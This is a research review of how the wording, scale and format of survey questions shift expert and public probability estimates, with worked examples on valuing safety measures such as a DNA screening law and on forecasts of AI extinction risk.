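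The number needed to treat is poorly suited to this purpose. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review of many kinds of study, includes one in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial whatever its number needed to treat. Some of those who disagreed had misread the figure. For a law that cuts the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.0% to 0.5%, the equivalent is 200 years of enforcement for each epidemic prevented. A reader could easily take this to mean that the law does nothing for the first 200 years. Equal increases in the number also don't represent equal losses of benefit. An increase from 100 to 200 corresponds to a loss of half a percentage point, while an increase from 1,000 to 1,100 corresponds to a loss of less than a hundredth of a point.

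For safety measures, the relative format can even reverse a ranking, as two invented measures show:

| | Risk without it | Risk with it | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 0.02% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.01 points | 10 |
| Measure B | 2.0% | 1.8% | 10% | 0.2 points | 200 |

The last column assumes a harm that kills 100,000 people. Measure A's relative risk reduction is five times measure B's, but B prevents twenty times as many deaths. If funders respond to percentages as clinicians do, the team behind A will benefit from reporting only the 50% relative reduction.

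The relative figure has a scientific use, which is a reason to record it next to the two risks. According to the protocol, relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones. A drug that halves the risk of a heart attack in one group of patients may roughly halve it in another group whose risk is much lower, even though the absolute reduction would be much smaller there.

Researchers who study forecasts face the same choice when they report a change in experts' opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which experts and superforecasters estimated global risks and tried to persuade one another. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the results with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Over the tournament, the AI experts' estimate of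 the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap between the two groups shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to about 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger thinks there was not much convergence if one cares about the ratio.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also asked the public about extinction, and the format of the questions greatly affected their answers. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median answers fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

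It then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form that listed about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table compares their medians with the tournament medians. The tournament medians for total extinction come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

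| Group and format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, "1 in X" with reference events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, and its estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although respondents had received no new information about AI.

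The estimated value of a mitigation depends on the starting risk. If the risk of extinction from AI is 2%, a safety measure that halves it removes one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, the same measure removes 1 in 60 million, or about 130 expected deaths. A government might accept major economic disruption to achieve the first reduction, but the second would have to compete with road-safety schemes.

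The second form introduced both the "1 in X" scale and the list of reference events, so the survey does not show that the "1 in X" format alone caused the drop. Separating their effects would take four groups, with each scale shown both with and without the list.

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three studies in which people estimated the likelihood of rare hazards on scales such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected their estimates. Showing people the likelihoods of other hazards did not reduce this effect, but it tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, with less change for more common ones. It did not detectably improve the agreement between people's estimates and their ratings of the same risks on other scales.

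Percentages might produce high answers because most percentages that people meet in daily life are between 1% and 99%. Someone who thinks an event is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 2% because small percentages seem to start there. Expressing the public's later answer as a percentage would mean writing 0.0000067%. Karger gives a similar explanation, saying that people who give a low number often do not know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. When asked for a number, she said, in his paraphrase, maybe 15%.

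But the "1 in X" answers are not clearly closer to what people believe. When the institute removed the lowest-probability events from the list in a further follow-up, it found that several respondents were simply choosing the lowest number on offer. Karger is unsure whether they were badly miscalibrated, meaning that their probabilities do not match how often such things happen, or only wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they only meant that the risk was very low, then "1 in 30 million" meant "hardly any", and perhaps "2%" did too. Multiplying either figure by eight billion lives would then give a precise number that the respondent had never considered.

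Whether experts' estimates would also shift matters most for valuing safety measures. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it was probably smaller among tournament participants. Most of the experts had already thought carefully about these risks, so the question had less influence on them, and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than the public.

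Both points are plausible, but an effect much smaller than the public's shift could still be huge. If the second form lowered the superforecasters' estimate for AI by a factor of one thousand, one six-hundredth of the public's shift, their estimate would still fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had not yet tried the second form on superforecasters or experts. Until somebody does, the experts' 3% is hard to use in a calculation that depends on its absolute size.

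Karger sees this as a measurement problem that researchers can work on. Nobody can usefully check a forecast of human extinction in 2100 against the outcome, but researchers can ask people about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning, and see which way of asking gives the most accurate answers. Pavel Atanasov, a collaborator of the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. With forecasts collected from a few hundred people, some methods were doing better than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

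Karger tried the idea out on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. This is one person and one question, but it shows that a reference event can raise an estimate as well as lower it, possibly by giving the person something to reason from.

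We have yearly statistics on lightning deaths and none on extinctions, so a method that works for lightning might fail for extinction. Karger suggests working up through intermediate cases, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person fifty years from now, where the statistics help but are not enough.

### Asking for the change or for both levels

Researchers can obtain a mitigation value by asking experts directly how much a measure would reduce the risk, or by asking for the risk in scenarios with and without it and subtracting. If experts were consistent, both methods would give the same value.

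Comerford and Soll (2025), in *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*, tested the equivalent choice for changes over time. Many Americans had said the economy was getting worse when it was recovering. Comerford and Soll suspected *attribute substitution*, in which people unwittingly answer an easier question than the one asked. Someone asked whether the economy has improved should judge it now and a year ago and compare the two, but it is easier to notice that things feel bad and answer "worse".

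In the first study, 518 members of a US online panel answered questions about the economy in April 2012, when the country was coming out of a deep recession. Some said directly whether the economy would get better or worse over the next year. The others rated the current economy and the economy they expected in a year, and the researchers compared the two ratings.

| Forecast for the next year | Better | Same | Worse |
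|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Two separate ratings | 58% | 36% | 6% |

Unemployment fell from 8.2% to 7.5% over that year. Democrats and Republicans also differed less on the separate ratings than on the direct question. With "better" scored as 1 and "worse" as −1, the gap between them was 0.16 on the separate ratings and 0.85 on the direct question.

Participants in the second study gave numerical estimates, so it is the closest of the three to valuing a measure. Comerford and Soll asked 1,177 people how far Donald Trump's approval rating had moved over a year, and another 507 how far Joe Biden's favourability rating had moved over three months. Each person estimated the change directly and also the earlier and later ratings. Trump's rating had risen by four points and Biden's had fallen by three. For Trump, the typical error (the square root of the average squared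 error) was 18 points when people estimated the change directly and 10 when it was calculated by subtracting their earlier rating from their later one. For Biden, the errors were 28 points for direct estimates and 16 for subtraction. Democrats who answered directly estimated that Biden's rating had risen by 19 points.

People's direct estimates of the change in Trump's ratings were skewed by how popular they thought he was. If two people's estimates of his earlier and later ratings implied the same change, but one person put both ratings ten points higher, that person's direct estimate of the change was also about six points higher on average. A third study, in which 610 people forecast business conditions in both formats, found the same pattern.

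Partisan cheering, which Comerford and Soll consider as an explanation, does not fit the results. With Barack Obama in office, Democrats who wanted to cheer for their side should have been especially positive when asked directly about the economy, but they were less positive than Democrats' separate ratings implied. Random error does not fit the results either. Subtracting one noisy answer from another combines the noise in both, which would have made the subtracted forecasts split more evenly between better and worse than the direct forecasts did. Instead, the direct forecasts split more evenly.

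The results on accuracy are weaker than those on consistency. As Comerford and Soll acknowledge, they could check only five outcomes. The true changes in the polls were small, so any format that produced smaller estimates would have looked more accurate. The respondents were ordinary Americans judging familiar subjects, some of which they felt strongly about, rather than specialists comparing two futures.

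Still, the mechanism could easily affect an expert. Someone asked directly how much a screening law would reduce the risk of an epidemic might answer according to how worried they are about epidemics. Asking for the two risks separately gives that worry a chance to cancel out. Whether it does depends on the kind of error, as an invented example shows:

| | Without the law | With the law | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
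|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 50% |
| Expert adds one point to each | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 25% |
| Expert doubles each | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 points | 50% |

Subtracting one answer from the other removes an error that adds the same amount to both, but not one that multiplies both by the same factor. The shift in the institute's public survey looks much more like multiplication. An expert who overstates every risk by a factor of a thousand will overstate the absolute reduction by the same factor, but will get the relative reduction right. Neither the absolute nor the relative reduction corrects an error that affects only one scenario, such as when an expert who likes the law is too optimistic about the future with it.

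Subtracting one estimate from the other also works only if both are precise enough to show the difference. An expert who thinks the law would cut a risk from 1% to 0.5%, but answers in whole percentages, may write 1% for both scenarios, which values the law at zero, or 1% and 0%, which doubles its value. "1 in 100" and "1 in 200" avoid the rounding but are awkward to compare. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* cites evidence that people compare risks more easily when the denominator is the same. For a risk of around 1%, "10 in 1,000" and "5 in 1,000" would work, but a much rarer harm would need a larger denominator.

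Asking for both risks is therefore the better default when estimating an absolute reduction. The main exception is an expert like the virologist in the first section, who can judge the relative reduction but not the number of would-be attackers. It makes more sense to ask that expert directly for the relative reduction and get the baseline risk from someone who has studied the attackers.

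## Experiments on how a hypothetical scenario is described

Survey writers choose how to describe the events in a scenario, as well as a scale for the answer. In a survey about DNA screening, they could ask about "a human-caused epidemic", or they could list a release by a terrorist group, a release by a lone attacker, a laboratory accident and any other human cause. Both descriptions cover the same epidemics, so an expert should give them the same probability. The writers must also choose whether to tell experts that Congress has passed a screening law, ask them to suppose it has, or ask them to imagine someone imposing it. These can be different questions with different correct answers, and experiments can show whether people treat them differently.

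### Naming an event or listing its parts

*Unpacking* an event means listing the particular ways it could happen instead of naming it as a whole. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained its effects by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, set out the formula. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

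P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. The theory also assumes that if an event H consists of two parts, H₁ and H₂, then in general

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

For example, "homicide" has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", which in turn has no more support than the two kinds of homicide have in total when people judge them separately.

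Suppose an expert is judging whether the next epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths will be human-caused or natural. In this invented example, "human-caused" has a support of 2 and "natural" a support of 8, so the expert gives a human cause a probability of 2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 20%. Rewording the question could change this estimate without teaching the expert anything new about epidemics. If the question names terrorists, lone attackers and laboratory accidents, the support for a human cause might rise to 3 and its probability to 3 ÷ (3 + 8) = 27%. If the question instead lists the animals from which a natural virus could spread, the support for a natural cause might rise to 12, and the probability of a human cause would fall to 2 ÷ (2 + 12) = 14%.

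Listing possibilities can remind people of ones they had forgotten or draw their attention to ones they already had in mind. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found signs of both. They gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list with appendicitis and two more diagnoses added. On average, everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy received 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one, while gastroenteritis received 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Some of the doctors with the short list may not have thought of the other diagnoses.

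Forgetting is a poor explanation for the second experiment. The researchers described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

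One of the four outcomes has to happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but the estimates add up to 164%. Physicians know that a patient might live for five years, but those asked about another outcome seem to have given that possibility too little weight. The formula produces a similar total if people give the unnamed outcomes only half the support they would get if each were named separately. With four equally supported outcomes, each would get 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 40%, for a total of 160%.

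Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overestimate whatever a question asks about. They asked half of a group of 149 medical students for the probability that a patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the other half for the probability that the same patient would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the estimates were consistent when there were only two outcomes and neither was broken down. Asking for the chance of an epidemic or for the chance of no epidemic may therefore matter little to the estimate itself, even though survival and mortality figures led physicians to choose different treatments in the lung cancer experiment.

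When evidence fits every possibility, the probabilities people give add up to even more than 100%. Koehler and colleagues told 115 Stanford students and staff that a student was majoring in one of four social sciences and had taken a certain course, then asked for the probability of each major. Only seven people gave totals of 100% or less, and the totals were higher when the course suited all four majors, like statistics, than when it suited none of them particularly well, like French literature. Something similar could happen if an epidemic broke out and investigators asked experts, in separate questions, how likely it was that a state, a terrorist group or a lone attacker had started it. News that synthetic DNA had become cheaper might raise all three answers, even though all three causes can become more likely only if some other cause becomes less likely.

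Engineers meet the same problem in *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; first published in 1978) used a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven branches that included the battery, the ignition and "all other problems". Participants divided 100 imagined cars that would not start among the branches. Some saw a tree with three branches missing, so they should have assigned the cars from those branches to "all other problems". College students assigned far too few. Experienced mechanics did better, but the increase in "all other problems" was still only about half of what it should have been.

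Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important, while adding detail to the whole tree had small effects. So detail matters mainly when one part of a description has more of it than the rest.

People might also neglect what a list leaves out for a good reason. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that the missing causes do not come to mind, that people are unsure which branch a fault belongs to, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes. Such trust would be sensible in many surveys. An expert who sees laboratory accidents on a list may infer that the survey's designers have evidence about them. But trust cannot fully explain the neglect, because the heart attack totals were far above 100% even though the physicians knew that colleagues were judging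 other outcomes.

### Adding detail to a story

Unpacking an event into possibilities joined by "or" leaves the event unchanged, whereas adding a condition with "and" narrows it, so its probability cannot rise. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether people's estimates follow this rule, using 115 participants at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations.

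Any future that includes both an invasion and a suspension of relations also includes a suspension, so the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Yet the geometric mean estimate was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone. A suspension is hard to imagine without a cause, and an invasion supplies one. No forecaster gave contradictory answers, because each saw only one version, but a client who commissioned the two estimates from different people would have received numbers that can't both be right.

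Descriptions of catastrophic risk are often stories. An expert might give a higher probability to "a dismissed laboratory technician orders DNA from four suppliers, assembles a virus and starts an epidemic" than to "someone uses ordered DNA to start an epidemic", even though the first is only one way the second could happen.

A safety measure can still be described in detail. An expert who reads that a screening law takes effect on 1 January 2028 and covers private buyers takes those facts as given and does not estimate their probability. Details in the outcome cause the problem, because the expert's estimate is supposed to account for how likely they are.

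### More violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, tested unpacking on professional observers of world politics. One of the events they used was the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. Nearly two weeks after the discovery, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. The experts knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, but had to judge how likely other endings had been while it was still going on.

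For successive days of the crisis, the experts estimated the probabilities of some kind of peaceful ending and of a more violent one. Some experts judged the more violent endings as a single set. Others divided them by whether the fighting stayed in the Caribbean or spread beyond it, and by whether there were fewer than 100 casualties or at least 100. They then divided the deadlier endings by whether nuclear weapons were used. The resulting six kinds of violent ending do not overlap, and together they cover the whole set.

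On any given day, the probabilities of a peaceful ending and a more violent one must add up to 1. The experts' estimates added up to only slightly more than 1 when they judged the violent endings as a whole, but to well above 1 when the researchers added up the six separate estimates instead. For example, a hypothetical expert might put a peaceful ending at 70% and a violent one at 32%, for a total of 102%. If the same expert considered the six violent endings one by one and gave them an average of 9%, which seems reasonable for any one of them, those alone would come to 54%, and the total would be 124%.

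This is as clear a wording artifact as one could ask for, and the experts had plenty of knowledge about the case.

It is less clear which answers were closer to the truth. If the estimates sum to more than 1, some of them are too high, but estimates that sum to 1 can also be wrong. An expert who says 70% and 30% is consistent but may still underestimate how close the world came to war, because a peaceful ending is easier to explain once people know it happened.

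Tetlock and Lebow also worried about this error. In another part of their research, they asked experts about *close-call counterfactuals*, which are claims that history could easily have turned out very differently. Experts who were strongly committed to a general theory of world politics and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject such claims about outcomes their theory already explained. Working through particular what-if scenarios could weaken these convictions, and many experts surprised themselves.

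The experts least attached to settled explanations inflated the total most. Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into exploring imaginary worlds, the more they risk giving too much probability to too many of them. This complicates choosing people to value safety measures, because a willingness to consider many alternatives is usually a good quality in a forecaster. When given a long list of dangers, an open-minded panel may need more safeguards against overestimation than a dogmatic one.

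As a remedy, Tetlock and Lebow suggest that an expert first consider why the crisis ended as it did, then how it could have ended otherwise, and adjust both sets of answers until they are consistent. For an epidemic, the expert would estimate the risk as a whole, estimate it again route by route, and explain any difference.

That comparison is particularly important for rare events. In the missile crisis study, the error was obvious because the probabilities added up to more than 1. But if an expert gives six routes to an epidemic a yearly probability of 0.5% each, the total is only about 3%, which reveals no inconsistency unless the expert is also asked about the epidemic as a whole and gives a different answer, which might be 1%.

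### When a list makes little difference

The size of the effect depends greatly on what people do after reading the list. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested 32 men who had planned searches for people lost in the wilderness. They looked at a map and judged how likely it was that a missing deer hunter was inside or outside the search area. Half of them then considered five places where he could have left the area. The probabilities they gave these places added up to 72% on average, compared with the 19% they had first given to his being outside.

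Hill then asked them again for the overall probability, and the average rose only to 22%. The other half of the sample had considered five segments inside the search area, and their estimate of the probability that the hunter was outside fell from 16% to 14%. The groups' changes differed by more than chance would readily explain, but only 11 of the 32 planners raised their overall estimate for the possibility they had unpacked.

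Adding up separate answers therefore almost quadrupled the estimate, while thinking about the parts and then judging the whole again changed it by three percentage points. The planners may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given, so the second procedure might have a larger effect on someone who had not already answered. The missile crisis study added up separate answers, so its sums do not show how much an expert's overall view of the crisis would have changed.

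Some lists of examples leave probability estimates about the same or lower them. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 British and American students questions such as how likely it was that a happy eight-year-old who loved her stuffed animals hated some types of pets. The average answer across the questions was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") and 44.6% with an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that students gave "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than "death from a natural cause", a result that support theory rules out.

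Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people who read a general term already have its typical examples in mind, so mentioning those examples adds nothing and mentioning atypical ones lowers the judgement. They also note that two supporters of support theory predicted that unpacking would increase judgements in three experiments and found this increase in two.

Their lists named one or two examples and covered everything else with a general phrase, whereas people judged the six endings to the missile crisis separately. Survey questions often resemble these lists. A question about "an epidemic started by a doomsday cult, or by any other human cause" might get a lower answer than one about "a human-caused epidemic" if the expert finds the cult far-fetched. A campaigner who adds an exotic danger to make the baseline sound worse could therefore achieve the opposite.

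Knowledge of the subject helps somewhat. The mechanics missed less than the students did, and *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree were less biased by missing branches, though they did not fully correct for them. Experience in making the judgement itself did not appear to help in Hill's sample. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners raised their estimate for the possibility that they had unpacked, compared with three of the 16 less experienced ones, though the difference was not statistically significant.

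Mechanics see many cars that will not start and find out what was wrong with most of them, but nobody has comparable practice with epidemics started by attackers. In this respect, an expert valuing a screening law is more like the missile crisis experts, whose probability estimates did not add up to nearly 1 despite their knowledge of the case.

### What lists do to a mitigation value

A mitigation value depends on two risks, and a list can change either one. Suppose that an expert who reads only general terms puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.0% without a screening law and 0.5% with it. Suppose also that unpacking multiplies a risk by 1.6, roughly the excess in the heart attack experiment. The writer can unpack the dangers in the baseline scenario, the ways the law could fail in the intervention scenario, or both:

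| What the survey lists | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Mitigation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| Dangers in the baseline | 1.6% | 0.5% | 1.1 points |
| Ways the law could fail | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| Both | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8 points |

The law's estimated value more than doubles if the survey's baseline describes a terrorist group, a lone attacker and a careless laboratory, and the survey then asks about "the risk with the law in place". It falls by more than half if the survey instead lists attackers who give false names, suppliers abroad that ignore the law and laboratories that make their own DNA. Supporters of the law will tend to think of the first list and opponents of the second, and neither side has to say anything false.

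Like any error that multiplies both risks, unpacking both scenarios to the same degree leaves the relative risk reduction at 50% but inflates the absolute reduction. Part of any gap between the first row and the last may not be error, because the longer list improves the estimate if the expert had forgotten about laboratory accidents. Similarly, doctors who read the longer list of diagnoses could probably treat the patient better than those who had not thought of appendicitis.

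Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. For the screening law, a survey could list the same dangers in both scenarios and ask for the risk from each with and without the law. An expert would then consider the law's weaknesses under each danger, such as a lone attacker finding a supplier abroad, instead of treating them as extra ways for an epidemic to start. For search teams, Hill suggests that half the planners unpack the possibility that the missing person is inside the search area and the other half unpack the possibility that they are outside. A survey could give half its experts a list of dangers and the other half a list of ways the law could fail. The gap between the two groups' estimates would show how much the lists mattered, although averaging the estimates would not necessarily give the right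 answer.

### Learning, supposing and intervening

Experts estimating mitigation value must always suppose something that has not happened. According to probability theory, the probability someone gives to an epidemic while supposing that a law has passed should equal the probability they would give after learning only that it has passed. In 2012 Jiaying Zhao and colleagues reported three experiments in which supposing that something was true changed people's estimates less than learning that it was true.

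If experts behave in the same way, hypothetical questions will make measures look weaker than they are. The expert already lives in a world without the law and only has to suppose the world with it, so if they don't fully suppose it, their estimate with the law will be too close to their estimate without it. An expert who learned from real news that the law had passed would also learn other things, such as which party voted for it and what had alarmed that party. Outside the laboratory, part of any gap between supposing and learning would therefore be a specification difference.

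In six studies published in 2005, Steven Sloman and David Lagnado tested whether ordinary people distinguish between observing something and making it happen. In one kind of problem, the movement of one part of a rocket ship causes another part to move. If we observe that the second part is still, the first has probably stopped too, but if someone is holding the second part still, we have no reason to think the first has stopped. People generally drew this distinction when the problem described one thing as causing another, but did so less consistently when it used "if... then" wording.

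This is fairly encouraging for surveys that ask about causes. People without training in statistics can apparently estimate a measure's effects without assuming that its usual causes are also present, as a causal forecast requires, but they need wording that makes the causal relation clear, unlike "If Congress passes the law."

The verb form gives a further cue. *Conditionals and the Hierarchy of Causal Queries* (Skovgaard-Olsen, Stephan and Waldmann, 2021) compared indicative conditionals, such as "if people wear masks, the virus will spread less", with counterfactual ones, such as "if people had not worn masks, the virus would have spread more". It found that people could accept one kind while rejecting the other, but accepted that one event had caused another only if they accepted both. The results fit the view that an indicative conditional means that one thing is evidence for another,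 while a counterfactual one means that it makes a causal difference.

The two can differ when a legislature acts mostly after shocks. In that case, it is reasonable to say "if the law passes, there will probably be more harm than usual," but it is false that "if the law had not passed, there would have been less harm."

Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues review earlier experiments in which people judged the probability of indicative conditionals, which are sentences of the form "if A, then C". People's answers followed the probability of C given A fairly well when A made C more likely, but not when A made C less likely or made no difference to it. In those cases, people tended to find the sentence itself defective. For example, "If Paul is wearing a shirt, then his car will suddenly break down" sounds wrong even to someone who expects the car to break down.

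A survey about a safety law should ask for the probability of an epidemic in a year when the law is in force, rather than the probability that "if the law passes, there will be an epidemic". An expert who thinks the law makes an epidemic less likely may reject the "if" sentence and answer close to zero, even if they believe a substantial risk remains. The first wording avoids this problem.

Questions about causes also differ in the kind of judgment they require. In *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation*, Shou and Smithson (2015) showed 73 American adults results from imaginary experiments on whether a protein switches a gene on or off. After each set of results, participants said how likely it was that the protein caused the gene's change, how strong the relationship was, and how many genes out of 100 the protein would switch. The type of question changed the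 average answer and the amount of disagreement. Participants always answered the three questions in the same order, which may have contributed to these differences. In a follow-up, people gave lower and more varied answers when predicting an effect from a cause than when judging whether a cause had produced an effect.

The questions about prediction and responsibility had different correct answers. In one of the imaginary experiments, the gene was on in 25% of the DNA strands without the protein and in 50% of those with it. If the protein only ever switches genes on, it switched on 25 of every 75 that would otherwise have been off, so it should switch on about 33 out of 100 genes that are off. But of every 50 genes that were on with the protein, 25 would have been on anyway, so the chance that the protein was responsible for any one of them being on is 50%. In another experiment, the figures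 were 50% and 75%, so the correct answers were 50 out of 100 for the prediction and 33% for the protein's responsibility.

Answers to the corresponding questions about a safety measure can differ much more. If a screening law cuts the yearly risk of an epidemic from 1.0% to 0.5% and never causes one, it prevents half of the epidemics that would otherwise occur. Yet after a year with the law and without an epidemic, the chance that the law prevented one that year is only about 0.5%. The same expert could therefore correctly answer 0.5% to an official who asks "did the law save us?" and 50%, a hundred times as much, to one who asks "how much does the law help?"

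These experiments on supposing, observing and intervening mostly tested students and other members of the public, using problems about rocket ships, genes and cars. Experts on biosecurity or AI know more about causes in their own field, which should help them imagine what a measure would change. But they also know more about why governments adopt such measures, so an expert who has watched Congress for twenty years may find it harder than a student would to imagine a screening law passing without an attack to prompt it.

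## Studies in which experts forecast the effect of a policy

In a randomised trial, one group gets the policy and a similar group does not, and the difference between their results shows the policy's average effect. Researchers who collect forecasts of that effect can therefore see which way of asking produces the most accurate forecasts. By contrast, most of the experiments on framing and unpacking could show only that two wordings produced different answers.

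The policies in these trials are modest, such as higher piece rates and teacher training. Nobody can run a trial on epidemics. But a forecaster, much like an expert valuing a screening law, has to judge how much a measure would change an outcome.

### Seeing one option or all of them

People who forecast a policy's effect usually look at the alternatives side by side, while the people who live under the policy may know only one of them. Imas, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy*, tested whether this difference affects the accuracy of forecasts. In their first experiment, 911 online workers had an hour to collect up to 30 links to pictures of exotic flowers. Each worker earned either 2 or 10 cents a link and did not know about the other rate.

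Another 1,194 people tried the task and then forecast how many links the workers had found on average. In *joint prediction*, each person saw both pay rates and forecast the average for each. In *separate prediction*, each person saw only one rate, so the predicted effect of higher pay was the difference between the two groups' forecasts.

| Average number of links | At 2 cents | At 10 cents | Difference |
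|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' actual results | 13.3 | 15.8 | 2.6 |
| Separate forecasts | 18.9 | 20.8 | 1.9 |
| Joint forecasts | 14.2 | 22.7 | 8.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) Separate forecasts gave nearly the right effect, and joint forecasts gave one more than three times too large.

Averaged over the two rates, joint forecasts of output were closer to the workers' results than separate forecasts were. Joint forecasters were almost exactly right about the low rate and about seven links too high for the high rate, while separate forecasters were about five links too high for both. Separate forecasters still estimated the difference between the rates more accurately, because subtraction removed most of their error. A mitigation value is also a difference, so accuracy about differences matters more for estimating it than accuracy about levels.

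In the second experiment, workers had five minutes to drag sliders on a screen to set positions. Those paid 1, 5 or 10 cents for every ten sliders completed an average of 44.0, 43.5 and 43.2 sliders respectively, with no detectable difference between the rates. Joint forecasters expected the highest rate to produce 19 more sliders than the lowest. Separate forecasters also overestimated the effect, but they expected only about five more.

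The same error can lead people to overpay. In this experiment, Imas and colleagues also asked 108 people to act as managers and choose which of the three rates to pay, with a bonus that depended on profit. They told the managers that the workers knew of only one rate. The lowest rate was the most profitable, but only 13% of managers chose it, while 56% chose the middle rate and 31% the highest. On average, the managers made 18% less profit than the lowest rate would have earned. A funder who compares a world with a safety measure to a world without it is in a similar position and might also overpay for the measure.

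The third experiment measured how many times workers could alternate between typing "a" and "b" in ten minutes. The average score was 48 points lower when their pay rose from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points, and 70 points lower when a donation to the Red Cross rose by the same amount. Neither difference was statistically significant. Joint forecasters predicted a gain of 263 points from the pay increase and 149 from the donation increase, while separate forecasters predicted a gain of 53 and a loss of 81.

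All these forecasters were members of the public. But the typing task came from an earlier study in which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked academic experts to forecast the results of many incentive schemes, all shown together. The experts also overestimated the effect of the larger donation, expecting it to add 103 points. This suggests that expertise does not prevent the error, although no experts were shown the schemes separately for comparison.

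The same experts did well by another standard. *Predicting experimental results* reports that the average forecast of 208 academic experts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results across 15 treatments. A correlation measures whether forecasts rise and fall with the results. It would be the same if every predicted difference were three times too large, so a high correlation does not rule out the problem that Imas and colleagues found. They suggest that joint prediction may be the better method when a researcher only wants to rank the options.

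Individual experts have trouble even ranking policies. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large trials. Individual experts picked the better of two policies only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Predicting experimental results*, 96% of forecasters did worse than the average of all the forecasts.

### What this means for a survey with two scenarios

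A survey that shows each expert both the baseline and the intervention scenario uses joint prediction. If the scenarios differ only in that one contains a screening law, the law stands out, and an expert may infer from its inclusion that it must matter. Results from the survey on changes in the economy and in poll ratings favoured asking for two levels over asking directly for the change, but each respondent gave both levels. Imas and colleagues' results suggest that subtracting two answers from the same person can still overstate an effect.

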